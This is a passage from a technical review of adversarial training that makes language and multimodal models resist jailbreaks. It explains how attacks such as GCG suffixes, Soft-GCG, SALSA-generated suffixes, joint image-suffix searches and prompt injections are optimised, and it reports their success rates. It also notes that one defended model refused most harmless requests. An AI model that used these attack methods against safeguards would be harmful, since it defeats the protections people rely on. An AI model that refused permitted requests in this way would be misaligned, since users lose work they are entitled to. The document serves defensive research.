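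$$\frac{\sqrt{M_{test}}}{M_{train}}$$

where $M_{train}$ and $M_{test}$ are the lengths of the attacks in training and in testing. On this rule, resisting suffixes four times as long takes training suffixes only twice as long. The proof concerns a one-layer linear model doing regression, which is a long way from a chatbot, but the researchers also trained five open language models with GCG and found that attack success rose with this ratio. Training on 20-token suffixes reduced the success of suffixes of up to 120 tokens by at least 30% in every experiment. The result covers only suffixes, so it doesn't help against a request that someone has reworded.

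### Training on unfinished suffixes

The simplest way to save computation is to stop early. Lu and colleagues run GCG for 20 iterations per suffix during training. They don't give the number of candidates per iteration, but the usual 512 would mean 10,240 evaluations, or 4% of the full search.

Each GCG iteration changes one token. If 20 changes fell at random across a 20-token suffix, about seven positions would still hold their starting token at the end. The model may well refuse a request with such a suffix anyway, so the training loss would already be low and the update would change the model little. The model may also learn to refuse when it sees filler left over from the starting text, which a finished suffix would not contain. The networks that Mądry and colleagues trained on one-step image attacks failed in a similar way. Stopping early is riskier for text than for images because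 GCG keeps making gradual progress over hundreds of steps, whereas PGD's loss on their classifiers levelled off after a few.

Lu and colleagues provide some evidence on this from Bunny, a small open multimodal model that they trained for one pass through the data with different numbers of steps. The success rate below is the average over five types of attack from JailBreakV-28K:

| PGD steps on the image | GCG steps on the suffix | Attack success | Accuracy on ordinary questions |
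|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | No adversarial training | 26.6% | 55.4% |
| 0 | 10 | 27% | 49.6% |
| 10 | 0 | 7% | 51.3% |
| 20 | 10 | 7% | 54.7% |
| 10 | 50 | 2% | 48.6% |

Ten suffix steps with no image attack did not change average attack success, and two kinds of text jailbreak succeeded more often than on the untrained model. Adding 50 suffix steps to ten image steps reduced attack success from 7% to 2%, but also lowered accuracy somewhat. These results fit the idea that a model learns little from a weak search, but the evidence is thin because no two rows of the table differ only in whether the search ran for 10 or 50 suffix steps. The paper's text also describes the last row as having 10. The tests used fixed prompts, so they don't show how the models would do against newly optimised suffixes.

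It isn't certain how the inner loop updated the suffix. The paper names GCG, but its update rule for text moves the suffix along the sign of the gradient, as PGD does with pixels. That would work on token vectors but not on the tokens themselves. Anyone reproducing the method should check the code and occasionally run a full-length GCG search against the trained model. If 500 steps succeed where 20 fail, the model has learned to resist only the short search.

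### A pool of suffixes that follows the model

In 2024, Mazeika and colleagues made GCG practical for training by continuing earlier searches instead of starting each one from scratch. Their method, Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense (R2D2), keeps a pool of 180 test cases, each with its own target text. Before each weight update, it draws 8 cases from the pool and refines each with five GCG steps against the current model. The model then trains on the refined cases, which stay in the pool for later. Every 50 updates, R2D2 resets a random 20% of the pool to keep the attacks varied.

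Over 500 updates, this comes to 20,000 GCG steps. A full 500-step search for each of the 4,000 cases drawn would have taken two million steps. The whole training run took 16 hours on eight A100s, or 128 GPU-hours, whereas 4,000 searches of 20 minutes each would have taken over 1,300 GPU-hours.

A test case comes up about once every 22 updates, and one that was never reset would get roughly 111 steps over the whole run. That is far fewer than the usual 500, so these attacks are also unfinished by that standard. But the steps add up, and because the model changes only a little between a test case's turns, the old suffix is usually a good place to resume. The method of Lu and colleagues could use such a pool too, and the only extra requirement would be storage.

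R2D2 worked well against GCG, the attack used in its training. GCG succeeded 5.9% of the time on the resulting model, compared with 31.8% on Llama-2-7B-Chat, and could no longer reach a low loss. The model scored 6.0 on a conversation benchmark, while a comparable model without R2D2 training scored 6.5. Robustness improved less against attacks unlike GCG, such as those in which another language model writes and revises the prompt.

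In harsher later tests, *MixAT* (2025) found that persuasive rewordings still succeeded on 65% of harmful requests to the R2D2 model, compared with 87.5% for the same kind of model without a defence. On a set of harmless requests, R2D2 scored 30%, while the undefended model scored 100%. R2D2 had apparently learned to refuse many requests it should have answered, which a conversation benchmark is unlikely to reveal.

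*MixAT* also estimates how much suffixes help when a developer already trains on other attacks. Its method trains on reworded requests and perturbs their embeddings. Adding GCG suffixes to the training of Zephyr-7B, an open language model, cut the share of requests on which any attack in the test suite succeeded from 15% to 7.5%. The paper calls this improvement marginal and not worth eight times the computation. The scores move in steps of 2.5 points, which implies 40 test requests, so the halving reflects a difference of only three requests.

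### Replacing tokens with mixtures

Another approach is to make the search continuous. Soft-GCG, from Cakar and colleagues, doesn't commit to one token at each position until the end. For position $i$ it keeps a score for every token in the vocabulary, $\phi_i$, and turns the scores into a mixture:

$$\tilde{s}_i = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{\phi_i + g_i}{\tau}\right)$$

Here $g_i$ is random noise that helps the search avoid poor solutions, and $\tau$ is a temperature. The model's input is the weighted average of all the token vectors, so ordinary gradient descent can adjust the scores. Each step takes one forward and one backward pass instead of GCG's 512 trial evaluations.

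An attacker can't type a mixture of tokens, so Soft-GCG gradually lowers the temperature to shift the weight at each position onto one token. For example, if three tokens score 2, 1 and 0, a temperature of 2 gives them weights of about 51%, 31% and 19%, ignoring the noise. At a temperature of 0.1, the top token gets more than 99.99%. At the end, the method replaces each mixture with its highest-scoring token, which should make little difference by then.

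Cakar and colleagues report that Soft-GCG took 2.5 minutes and GCG took 81 minutes on the same hardware, making Soft-GCG 33 times faster. It also had a higher success rate on Llama-2-7B-Chat. At those speeds, running a search for each of 520 questions would take 22 hours instead of 702. Zou and colleagues had already tested a method based on the same kind of mixture, but it succeeded on at most 6% of harmful requests. Cakar and colleagues credit the gradual cooling for their better result.

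Soft-GCG's speed is easier to believe than its success rate, because the paper counted an attack as successful if the answer contained none of a list of refusal phrases. In the same paper, a GCG suffix after 200 steps succeeded 76% of the time by that list, but 0% according to each of two classifiers that detect harmful answers. Even with no suffix, the list counted 39% of answers as successes. Some of Soft-GCG's successes may likewise be gibberish or evasions.

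The method also did worse on larger models. Within the Gemma 3 family, its success rate was 58% with 1 billion parameters, 34% with 4 billion and zero with 12 billion. Larger models may have better safety training, but all the Gemma 3 models also have the 262,000-token vocabulary, so Soft-GCG must adjust over five million scores for a 20-token suffix. Cakar and colleagues could not separate the effect of safety training from that of vocabulary size.

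They recommend training against fast attacks like this but did not try it. A developer who does could keep the scores between model updates, much as R2D2 keeps its test cases. The developer would have to raise the temperature again each time before resuming optimization of a suffix, because a nearly finished suffix has almost no gradient towards other tokens. Measuring the loss after the final choice of tokens would also be sensible, since a model could learn to resist mixtures of tokens and still be vulnerable to real text.

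### Sampling from a learned distribution

*SALSA* (Rajput et al., 2026) needs no search once its generator is trained. The generator is a small variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress examples into a few random-looking numbers and to rebuild them. It was trained on 1,686 suffixes that GCG had produced against three open models. Feeding it fresh random numbers produces new suffixes that resemble the old ones and don't depend on the request.

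Generating 100 suffixes took 0.041 seconds, while GCG took 367 seconds per request in the same comparison. The reported success rates are 96% on Llama-2-13B-Chat and 100% on two other open models, and none of the three was used to produce the training suffixes. A separate safety model judged the answers, which is a better test than checking them against a list of phrases.

However, these rates count a request as broken if any of the 100 suffixes worked. Success on Llama-2-13B-Chat was 5% with one suffix per request and 73% with 25, almost exactly what 25 independent tries with a 5% chance each would give. GCG's rate on that model was 22%, apparently with a single suffix per request. So an average sampled suffix is weaker than one found by GCG's search, and the method succeeds by generating many. The 0.041 seconds also excludes the time to run the target model on 100 prompts and judge the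 answers, as well as the original GCG searches.

A success rate of 5% per sample matters less in training, because a developer can compute the attack loss for 100 samples in 100 forward passes and train on the most effective ones. This takes about 2,500 times fewer evaluations than a full GCG search. A more serious limitation is that the generator doesn't change when the model does. After enough training, the model may refuse everything the generator produces but remain vulnerable to other kinds of suffixes. Rajput and colleagues acknowledge that the generator would need periodic retraining on newly collected suffixes. They propose using the generator in safety training but haven't tested this. It may be most useful for supplying starting points that a few GCG steps could adapt to the current model.

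### Optimising an image and a suffix together

An attacker on a multimodal model can change both inputs in the same message. Let $\ell(\delta, s)$ be the log-probability of the harmful target with image perturbation $\delta$ and suffix $s$, and let $s_0$ be a neutral suffix. Then

$$\max_{\delta,\,s}\; \ell(\delta, s) \;\ge\; \max\Big(\max_{\delta}\, \ell(\delta, s_0),\; \max_{s}\, \ell(0, s)\Big)$$

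because a joint attack can always leave one input alone. A model that resists perturbed images and suffixes separately may therefore still fail when it gets both.

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Align is not Enough*, search for such pairs by taking turns. They hold the suffix fixed for 50 gradient steps on the image, then hold the image fixed for 20 GCG steps on the suffix, and repeat the cycle 50 times. Each half of the search thus takes account of what the other has already achieved. They looked for one image and one suffix that would work on any request, and had GPT-4 judge the answers to 100 requests outside the training set:

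| Attack | LLaVA-7B | MiniGPT-v2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Image alone | 46% | 66% |
| Suffix alone, 20 tokens | 75% | 77% |
| Image and suffix, 10 tokens | 80% | 85% |

The joint attack scored five to eight points higher than the suffix alone, with a suffix half as long. But when any response without a refusal phrase counted as a success, the suffix alone did slightly better on LLaVA, 92% to 88%. Wang and colleagues did not limit the change to the image, so the gain could be smaller under a limit such as 8/255.

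The joint search takes 2,500 image steps and 1,000 suffix steps. With 128 candidates per suffix step, it evaluates 128,000 candidates, half as many as standard GCG, but the image steps add computation. Wang and colleagues also sample gradients at five nearby points for every step to keep the attack from overfitting to one model. A developer attacking its own model could skip this sampling and shorten the remaining search by keeping a pool of image and suffix pairs.

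Lu and colleagues also train on a perturbed image and a suffix together. As printed, though, their suffix loss doesn't include the image, which suggests that they optimise the two separately and then combine them. Separate optimisation takes less computation, but it misses suffixes that work only with a particular image. Wang and colleagues found that even separately made images and suffixes usually transferred better to other models as a pair than either did alone.

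Optimising the image and suffix jointly may train the model against strong images but weak suffixes. Pixels are much easier to optimise than tokens, so the image may lower the loss before the suffix has changed much, leaving the suffix search little to improve. Training batches should therefore also include suffixes optimised with a clean image or no image, especially since many harmful requests contain only text.

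## Perturbing embeddings in place of images and text

A perturbed image and an adversarial suffix both reach the language model as a sequence of vectors. A developer who only needs attacks to train against can therefore skip the vision encoder and the compute-intensive token search, and use ordinary gradient descent to optimise the language model's input vectors directly.

### Two blocks of free vectors

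Yin and colleagues' method, SafeMLLM, replaces the image and the suffix with two blocks of eight vectors each. The front block $P^h$ precedes the harmful request, where these models place the image, and the back block $P^t$ follows the request, where a suffix would be. The wording of the request does not change.

Each training iteration starts with four harmful requests from a set of 100. For each request $x_n$, GPT-4 Turbo writes a compliant opening $c_n$ and a refusal $r_n$, with varied wording so that the attack isn't tuned to a single phrase. The developer fills both blocks with the embeddings of random words, freezes the model and takes 40 gradient steps on the blocks. All four requests share the same blocks, so the attack is closer to a universal image than to one made for a single request. After the model update, the blocks start again from random words in the next iteration.

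The first part of the attack loss is the usual affirmative-target loss, summed over the $N$ requests:

$$\mathcal{L}_{target} = -\sum_{n=1}^{N} \log p_\theta(c_n \mid P^h, x_n, P^t)$$

If an attack raises the probability of the compliant opening from one in a million to 1% while the refusal stays at 60%, this loss falls sharply, but the model will still usually refuse. Yin and colleagues therefore wanted the attack to make the refusal less likely as well.

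The simplest way would be to minimise $\log p_\theta(r_n)$ directly, but they warn that this can make the model produce meaningless text. The term has no lower limit, so the optimiser can always gain by making the refusal less likely still. An easy way to make one particular sentence very unlikely is to disrupt the model's language altogether. A model that outputs gibberish isn't answering the harmful request, so the attack has failed even though its loss is low. They use a contrastive loss instead:

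$$\mathcal{L}_{contra} = -\sum_{n=1}^{N} \log \sigma\Big(\log p_\theta(c_n \mid P^h, x_n, P^t) - \log p_\theta(r_n \mid P^h, x_n, P^t)\Big)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The term depends only on the gap between the two log-probabilities. If the opening has a log-probability of −8 and the refusal −2, the gap is −6 and the gradient has a weight of 0.998. Once the gap reaches +6, the weight is 0.002 and the term has almost no further effect.

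The contrastive loss isn't enough on its own, because both probabilities can collapse as long as the gap between them stays wide. When Yin and colleagues dropped the target loss from both the attack and the model update, the trained model often produced strings of word fragments. The full attack minimises $\mathcal{L}_{target} + \lambda \mathcal{L}_{contra}$, with $\lambda = 0.1$.

They also removed one component at a time on three models with 13 billion parameters, including InstructBLIP, an open model that compresses each image with learned queries. They attacked the results with a universal image, optimised on 25 requests with no limit on the perturbation and tested on 100 others:

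| Version | MiniGPT-4 | InstructBLIP | LLaVA-1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 65% | 85% | 59% |
| Full method | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Without the front block | 5% | 23% | 1% |
| Without the back block | 2% | 1% | 0% |
| Without the target losses | 8% | 20% | 0% |
| Without the contrastive losses | 23% | 18% | 0% |

Removing either block leaves eight free vectors, so the difference between those two rows comes from position. A block where the image goes protects better against image attacks, most clearly on InstructBLIP. But training with only the back block still cut attack success on InstructBLIP from 85% to 23%, so much of the resistance doesn't depend on where the perturbation is. The LLaVA column is less informative because its numbers are low, which Yin and colleagues attribute to the safety training its language model already had. The ablation also doesn't test suffix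 attacks, which the back block is meant to counter.

### What the shortcut saves

In another experiment, Yin and colleagues replaced the front block with a real image and optimised its pixels together with the back block. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, a training iteration took 84 seconds with the image and 21 seconds with the free vectors. On the 13-billion-parameter version, it took 264 seconds with the image and 39 seconds with the free vectors. On the smaller model, the universal image attack succeeded on 5% of requests after training with real images and 6% after training with free vectors, a difference of one request. On the larger model, it succeeded on no requests after either kind of training.

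Much of the saving comes from using a shorter input. With a real image, the language model processes 576 vectors at each of the 40 steps. A third version kept those 576 vectors but perturbed them inside the language model, without computing pixel gradients. It took 56 seconds on the smaller model and 192 on the larger, so shortening the input seems to save more time than skipping the encoder.

This is the most direct evidence for the shortcut in multimodal models, since the rest of the method stayed the same. It covers two sizes of one model and one kind of image attack.

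### Do free vectors cover every real attack?

There is also an argument in principle for free vectors. Let $\mathcal{R}$ be the set of blocks that some real image or suffix produces, and let $\ell(P)$ be the log-probability of the harmful target given block $P$. If each block has $K$ vectors of $C$ numbers, then

$$\max_{P \in \mathcal{R}} \ell(P) \;\le\; \max_{P \in \mathbb{R}^{K \times C}} \ell(P)$$

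The blocks on the right include all those on the left, so if training makes the right-hand side small, no real image or suffix can make the harmful target likely, including attacks not yet invented. The developer wouldn't have to guess a perturbation budget or a suffix length. Yin and colleagues claim only that the two blocks unify attacks from different modalities.

The inequality holds, but SafeMLLM doesn't meet its conditions, because eight vectors can't reproduce an image that takes up 576 positions or a suffix of 20 tokens. Blocks long enough to do so would lose much of the saving. The earlier finding that training on short suffixes also helps against longer ones is a reason to hope that short blocks are enough, but the model would then be generalising to attacks that its training didn't cover.

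Even if a block of embedding vectors has the right length, most of the values it can take match no input that an attacker could send. Each vector in LLaVA-1.5-7B has 4,096 numbers, and each position in a text suffix can hold only one of 32,000 such vectors. An image's 576 vectors contain about 2.36 million numbers, but the model computes them all from 338,688 pixel values, so real images can vary along at most about a seventh as many dimensions as freely chosen vectors can.

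Nothing in the optimisation keeps the search among reachable inputs. Suppose an unreachable block makes compliance 99% likely, while the most effective real image makes it 60% likely. The search finds the unreachable block, and the model learns to refuse it. The next search finds another unreachable block, which makes compliance 95% likely, and training may end before any search finds the real image. The front block also starts out as word embeddings, and Bailey and colleagues found image features and text features too far apart to match, so the search may never come near the vectors of a real image.

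The right-hand side of the inequality is also a maximum over every possible block, which no search computes. SafeMLLM trains on 250 pairs of blocks, one pair per iteration, each from a single search of 40 steps. A model's refusal after all of these blocks doesn't guarantee that it will refuse after others. When Yin and colleagues tried blocks of 2, 8, 32 and 64 vectors on MiniGPT-4, robustness improved with length at first but got worse at 64, which they attribute to harder training. If coverage protected the model, a larger set of possible blocks should not have made it weaker.

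The coverage argument therefore doesn't establish that perturbing embeddings works. Most of the perturbed vectors can't be produced by any image or text, so any protection depends on the model generalising from them to inputs that can occur. Only experiments can measure how well it does this.

### Continuous adversarial training in text models

Most of those experiments come from text models. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, introduced continuous adversarial training (CAT). Their attack adds no new vectors. It shifts the embedding of each token in the harmful request, with PGD limiting the length of each shift:

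$$E(x_i) + \delta_i, \qquad \|\delta_i\|_2 \le \epsilon$$

In CAT, $\epsilon$ is between 5% and 10% of the average length of a token embedding. Two embeddings of average length that point in unrelated directions are about 1.4 times that length apart, so a shift this small would rarely reach another token. The allowed set therefore contains hardly any real text besides the original request, so whatever protection CAT gives can't come from covering other real text.

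Xhonneux and colleagues trained five models with CAT, and all five became more robust on average against real text attacks. As a control, they fine-tuned Gemma, a small Google model, on the same kind of data without perturbations, and its robustness did not improve. They also report a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under embedding attacks and its loss under GCG, but their p-value of 0.0075 is what a correlation that strong would give with only four models.

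The results against PAIR, in which another language model writes and revises the prompt, are less consistent. Xhonneux and colleagues found that PAIR succeeded 10% of the time on Zephyr-7B trained with CAT and 40% of the time on the R2D2 model, which Mazeika and colleagues trained on GCG suffixes. *MixAT* tested the released versions of both models and found the reverse, with PAIR succeeding 42.5% of the time on the CAT model and 7.5% on R2D2. Both studies used 40 requests from the same benchmark, so the result probably depends heavily on how the tester sets up PAIR.

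Estimates of the compute saved also differ. Xhonneux and colleagues count 299 times fewer passes through the model than R2D2 needs. *MixAT* reports that training Zephyr-7B took about 13 GPU-hours with CAT and 128 with R2D2, a tenfold difference. The comparison in GPU-hours is more useful for planning a budget.

CAT also helps somewhat against image attacks. Yin and colleagues applied it to the language models inside six multimodal models and then reattached the vision encoders. The average success rate of the universal image attack fell from 64% to 20%, even though the training used no images. Training on R2D2's real suffixes reduced it only to 32%, while SafeMLLM, with its front block, reduced it to 1.5%.

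Fu and Wang offer an explanation for why perturbing embeddings protects against attacks on the input. They study a very simple transformer, with one layer and linear attention, that predicts a number from $N$ worked examples in its prompt. In training, an attacker shifts the embedding of each example by up to $\epsilon$. In testing, the attacker shifts the last $M$ examples themselves by up to $\rho$. They prove that the error under the test attack is at most

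$$\mathcal{O}\left(\frac{(1 + M\rho^2/N^2)\,\sum_i \sigma_i^4}{\sigma_{\min}^4 + \epsilon^4}\right) + \mathcal{O}(1)$$

where the $\sigma_i$ are the singular values of the embedding matrix, which measure how much it stretches different directions, and $\sigma_{\min}$ is the smallest of them. The training radius $\epsilon$ appears only in the denominator. For a given embedding matrix, larger perturbations of the embeddings therefore lower the limit on the error that input attacks can cause. The proof doesn't need the perturbed embeddings to correspond to real inputs.

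The size of the effect depends on the radius. If $\sigma_{\min}$ is 1, a radius of 1 halves the first term, but a radius of 0.05 lowers it by about six parts in a million. Fu and Wang use 0.05 in their experiments on real language models, where the embeddings have a different scale, so the formula can't predict how much those models should gain. The second term never shrinks. The proof also replaces the training loss with an upper bound that is easier to solve, and the model in the proof does linear regression and does not refuse requests.

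Their experiments give the theory only modest support. The bound suggests keeping the singular values close together, so they penalized the spread of these values. On Vicuna-7B, an open chat model, a judge preferred the trained model's answers to those of an older model 37% of the time with plain CAT and 65% of the time with the penalty added. GCG's success rate rose only from 12.6% to 16.4%. But the version with the penalty also gave the adversarial loss a fifth of its usual weight, which could preserve ordinary ability on its own. Varying the strength of the penalty made no consistent difference.

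### Perturbing the model's inner layers

Weng and colleagues moved the perturbation further in. Their method, ADPO, normally perturbs pixels. In a second version they perturbed the activations of LLaVA-1.5-7B at layers 8, 16, 24 and 30 of its language model, past the point where image and text meet. ADPO has two parts, an adversarial version of the DPO loss and an adversarially trained reference model, the fixed model that DPO compares against. With images optimised separately for each of 200 requests, the attack success rates were:

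| Part of the method in use | Trained on perturbed pixels | Trained on perturbed layers |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial loss only | 8.5% | 31.5% |
| Adversarially trained reference model only | 1.0% | 2.5% |
| Both | 0.5% | 2.0% |

In the full method, the choice between perturbing pixels and inner layers makes a difference of three requests out of 200. With the adversarial loss alone, inner-layer training scored 33.0%, hardly better than ordinary DPO. The test used pixel attacks, which favours the model trained on pixels, but that model also did better against text jailbreaks paired with images (9.1% to 14.9%), where it had no such advantage. Ordinary DPO scored 9.6% on those jailbreaks, so perturbing the inner layers seems to have done some harm.

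Weng and colleagues suggest that the model overfitted to patterns that occur only in its inner layers. This would be the same problem of unreachable vectors, perhaps in a worse form, since activations at layer 24 are further removed from anything a user can send. The full method reaches near parity, which suggests that an adversarially trained reference model makes up for much of the weakness. The comparison is only indirect evidence about SafeMLLM, which perturbs the input rather than the inner layers.

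In the third version mentioned above, Yin and colleagues perturbed the input and four deeper layers, but kept the method otherwise similar. The universal image attack then succeeded on 10% of requests on LLaVA-1.5-7B, compared with 6% for free vectors. The difference is in the same direction, but amounts to only four requests out of 100.

### A negative result from prompt injection

The clearest failure of embedding perturbations comes from work on a different problem, prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document or web page that the model reads for an innocent user. *SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) trains models to resist these attacks. It uses only text as training data and excludes jailbreaks, where the user is the attacker. A model that resists injection has to ignore the hidden instruction and carry on with the user's task, so it isn't learning to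 refuse.

They gave each training example ten free vectors, initialised from common words such as "the" and "and", and placed them throughout the injected text, between its sentences or at its end. For each placement, they tried both five and ten optimisation steps before every update of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which they trained with DPO. None of the six configurations beat training on fixed injection texts with no optimisation. Injections succeeded 2.2% to 7.0% of the time after training with the vectors, compared with 1.8% after training on fixed texts and 98.1% with no defence.

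Ten steps gave lower success rates than five in every placement, but reduced the model's ordinary ability. With the vectors between sentences, the score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, fell from 45.2% to 25.9%. Chen and colleagues then stopped using embeddings and had another language model search for effective injections in plain text. They note that attackers on deployed systems can supply text but not arbitrary embeddings.

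The comparison is weaker evidence against embedding training than it looks, because the test used six fixed templates, much like the fixed texts in training. The model trained on fixed texts did very well on these templates, but an adaptive search with up to 800 attempts broke it in 89.1% of cases. The published results don't include the same search against the embedding-trained models, so those models may have done better or worse. The point about deployed attackers also applies less to images, because a user who uploads a picture can shift the model's input vectors by small amounts, though only in the directions that pixels allow.

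### Starting from real attacks

*MixAT* identifies a weakness of embedding perturbations and offers a partial remedy. In its tests of four open language models trained with CAT, at least one text attack in the suite succeeded for 67.5% to 92.5% of harmful requests. GCG suffixes seldom worked. Most of the successes came from rewordings, which don't resemble CAT's small shifts around the original request. Xhonneux and colleagues had noticed something similar in chats with their own models, which refused requests phrased like those in the training set but complied with politer versions.

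The remedy is to reword half of the requests persuasively first and then perturb the embeddings of the result. On Zephyr-7B, the attack success rates were:

| Training attack | GCG suffix | PAIR | At least one attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 97.5% | 100% |
| Perturbed embeddings of plain requests (CAT) | 12.5% | 55% | 67.5% |
| Reworded requests, no perturbation | 55% | 15% | 77.5% |
| Perturbed embeddings of plain and reworded requests | 12.5% | 0% | 15% |

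Training on rewordings alone left the model vulnerable to suffixes, and perturbing plain requests left it vulnerable to rewordings. Combining the two also did better than alternating between them, which left 22.5% of requests vulnerable. That gap is only three of the 40 test requests, but combining also did better on Llama-3-8B, where it left 25% vulnerable, compared with 37.5% for alternating. Embedding perturbations thus seem to work best as a way to extend real attacks with little compute.

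A multimodal version could perturb the vectors that the projector produces from a typographic image or a stored adversarial image. The encoder would run once per image instead of at every step, and the search would start from something an attacker can send. It would still be slower than SafeMLLM because the language model would have to process 576 image vectors. The inner-layer version that Yin and colleagues tested is the closest to this so far, but it started from arbitrary images rather than attacks.

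## Training the model on the simulated attacks

In each training iteration, the developer first finds an attack, then changes the model's weights so that it refuses the attacked request. The developer also trains the model on ordinary questions so that it doesn't learn to refuse everything. SafeMLLM, ADPO and E²AT (which Lu and colleagues first circulated as ProEAT) are published methods that do this for multimodal models, each with a different loss.

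### One iteration, and the data it needs

The procedure is much the same in all three:

1. Collect harmful requests. Pair each one with a refusal for the model to learn and a compliant answer, or the opening of one, for the attack to aim at. Collect ordinary questions about images, with good answers.
2. Draw a small batch of harmful requests, freeze the model's weights, and search for perturbations that make the compliant answers likely.
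3. Freeze the perturbations, compute the losses on the attacked requests and on a batch of ordinary questions, and update the weights.
4. Return to step 2 with the updated weights.

The sets of harmful requests are small:

| Method | Harmful requests | Ordinary examples |
|---|---|---|
| SafeMLLM | 100 text questions | 500 image questions |
| ADPO | 200 pairs of an image and a text | 500 image questions |
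| E²AT | 520 text questions, each with a perturbed ImageNet photograph | Samples from general instruction data, such as LLaVA's set of 80,000 |

Yin and colleagues run SafeMLLM for 250 iterations, each with four harmful and four ordinary examples. Training therefore uses each harmful question about ten times and each ordinary one about twice. Such a small set of harmful questions can still be useful for training because the search produces a new attack each time a question comes up.

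The wording of the refusals used in training affects both attack success and accuracy on ordinary questions. When Lu and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5 on a fixed reply beginning "I'm sorry, but I can't", attacks from JailBreakV-28K succeeded 0.8% of the time on average, and the model's accuracy on ordinary questions was 50.5%. With varied refusals from GPT-4, attack success was 5.4% and accuracy was 57.7%. Lu and colleagues explain that a fixed reply is easy to learn, and that the model then gives it to legitimate questions too.

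### Making refusal more likely than compliance

SafeMLLM's update reverses its attack. It holds the optimised blocks $P^h$ and $P^t$ around the request $x_n$ fixed, and changes the weights to make the refusal $r_n$ more likely than the compliant opening $c_n$. The loss to minimise is

$$-\sum_{n} \log p_\theta(r_n \mid P^h, x_n, P^t) \;-\; \lambda \sum_{n} \log \sigma\big(\log p_\theta(r_n \mid \cdot) - \log p_\theta(c_n \mid \cdot)\big) \;-\; \sum_{j} \log p_\theta(a_j \mid I_j, q_j)$$

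where the dots stand for the same attacked input. The first term is a refusal loss. The second is a contrastive loss, which favours the refusal over the compliant opening. The third is a utility loss on ordinary images $I_j$ with questions $q_j$ and answers $a_j$, to which the developer adds no perturbation.

The contrastive term replaces the $\log(1-p)$ penalty in the objective that Mazeika and colleagues introduced for text models. The difference matters when $p$ is the probability of a whole sentence, which is usually tiny because it is the product of the token probabilities. Suppose the compliant opening sentence has a probability $c$ of 0.0001 and the refusal has a probability $r$ of 0.00001, so the model is ten times more likely to produce the compliant sentence than the refusal. The gradient of the $\log(1-p)$ penalty against the compliant sentence has a weight of $c/(1-c)$, or about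 0.0001, so the penalty has almost no effect. The contrastive term gives the gradient a weight of $c/(c+r)$, or about 0.91.

Yin and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.1. On the 13-billion-parameter MiniGPT-4, smaller values gave less protection, while raising $\lambda$ as far as 10 changed attack success by only two percentage points. They left the vision encoder unchanged and trained the projector and the language model with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and learns small additions to them.

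### Preference training with a robust reference

ADPO has two training stages. In the first, Weng and colleagues use plain adversarial training to make a reference model. They perturb each harmful image with PGD, train the model to still give the preferred safe answer $y_p$, and add a utility loss weighted by $\alpha$.

The second stage is DPO with one change. The model in training sees the perturbed image, while the reference model sees the clean one:

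$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log \frac{p_\theta(y_p \mid x_{img}+\delta^*, x_{txt})}{p_{ref}(y_p \mid x_{img}, x_{txt})} - \log \frac{p_\theta(y_r \mid x_{img}+\delta^*, x_{txt})}{p_{ref}(y_r \mid x_{img}, x_{txt})}\right]\right)$$

Here $y_r$ is the rejected, harmful answer and $\delta^*$ is the perturbation that PGD found. The bracket is zero when the model favours the safe answer under attack exactly as strongly as the reference model does without an attack.

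Training continues past this point, and $\beta$ controls how far. Suppose the reference gives the safe answer a log-probability of −5 and the harmful one −40, and the model under attack has reached −3 and −90. The bracket is then 52. With $\beta = 0.1$, which Weng and colleagues used for ordinary DPO, the gradient has a weight of about 0.005 and training on this example is practically over. With $\beta = 0.01$, which they used for ADPO, the weight is still 0.37, so the model keeps moving away from the reference. This can make it more robust but can also damage its other answers.

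The earlier comparison of pixel and inner-layer attacks showed that the robust reference accounts for most of ADPO's protection. In DPO, the model usually starts as a copy of its reference. If ADPO does the same, the model is already robust before the preference stage begins. Weng and colleagues don't report how the reference model performs by itself, so we can't tell from their results how much the preference stage adds to ordinary adversarial training. A developer reproducing the method would benefit from measuring the reference model's robustness first, since the preference stage may be unnecessary.

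### Stable image features and automatic loss weights

E²AT begins with the projector. After PGD has found the image whose projected features lie furthest from the clean ones, Lu and colleagues train the projector to bring the two back together:

$$\min \; \big\| F_p(F_v(x_{img}+\delta)) - F_p(F_v(x_{img})) \big\|_2^2$$

A projector that gave the same output for every image would make this loss zero, but the model could no longer tell images apart. The formula as printed doesn't prevent this, because both sides change with the projector. The trained models still answer questions about images, so this evidently didn't happen, but for longer training at this stage it would be safer to compare the perturbed features with those from a frozen copy of the original projector.

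Joint training of the projector and language model follows. One loss rewards refusing a harmful request that comes with a perturbed image and a GCG suffix, and the other rewards good answers to ordinary questions. Their weights follow a running average $M$ of each loss:

$$M \leftarrow \beta M + (1-\beta)\,\mathcal{L}, \qquad w_{adv} = \frac{M_{adv}}{M_{adv}+M_{normal}}, \qquad w_{normal} = 1 - w_{adv}$$

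Here $\beta$ sets how slowly the average changes and is unrelated to the $\beta$ in DPO. If the running averages are 1.5 for attacked requests and 0.5 for ordinary questions, the attacked requests get a weight of 0.75. Once the model has learned to refuse and the averages are 0.1 and 0.9, the weight on attacked requests falls to 0.1. The developer sets upper and lower limits on this weight. Ordinary questions have many good answers, so their loss never gets close to zero, and late in training most of the weight goes to keeping the model useful.

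Weng and colleagues instead choose the weights by hand. Their $\alpha$ is 30 for LLaVA-1.5 and 0.6 for LLaVA-1.6, a fifty-fold difference between two versions of the same model, so a setting that works on one model may be badly wrong for another. But there is only slight evidence that automatic weights do better. When Lu and colleagues turned off automatic weighting for Bunny, accuracy after one pass through the data was 52.3%, compared with 54.7% in their best run of that length, and attack success hardly changed.

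They also add a term that compares both losses with those of a reference model:

$$\alpha\big[w_{normal}(\mathcal{L}_{normal} - \mathcal{L}^{ref}_{normal}) + w_{adv}(\mathcal{L}_{adv} - \mathcal{L}^{ref}_{adv})\big]$$

Lu and colleagues intend this term to keep the model's behaviour close to the reference. But if the reference is frozen, its losses are constants and contribute nothing to the gradient. The term then adds $\alpha$ times the gradient the model already had, which only makes each step larger. A penalty on the difference between the two models' output probabilities would have the intended effect.

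### Encoder, projector or language model

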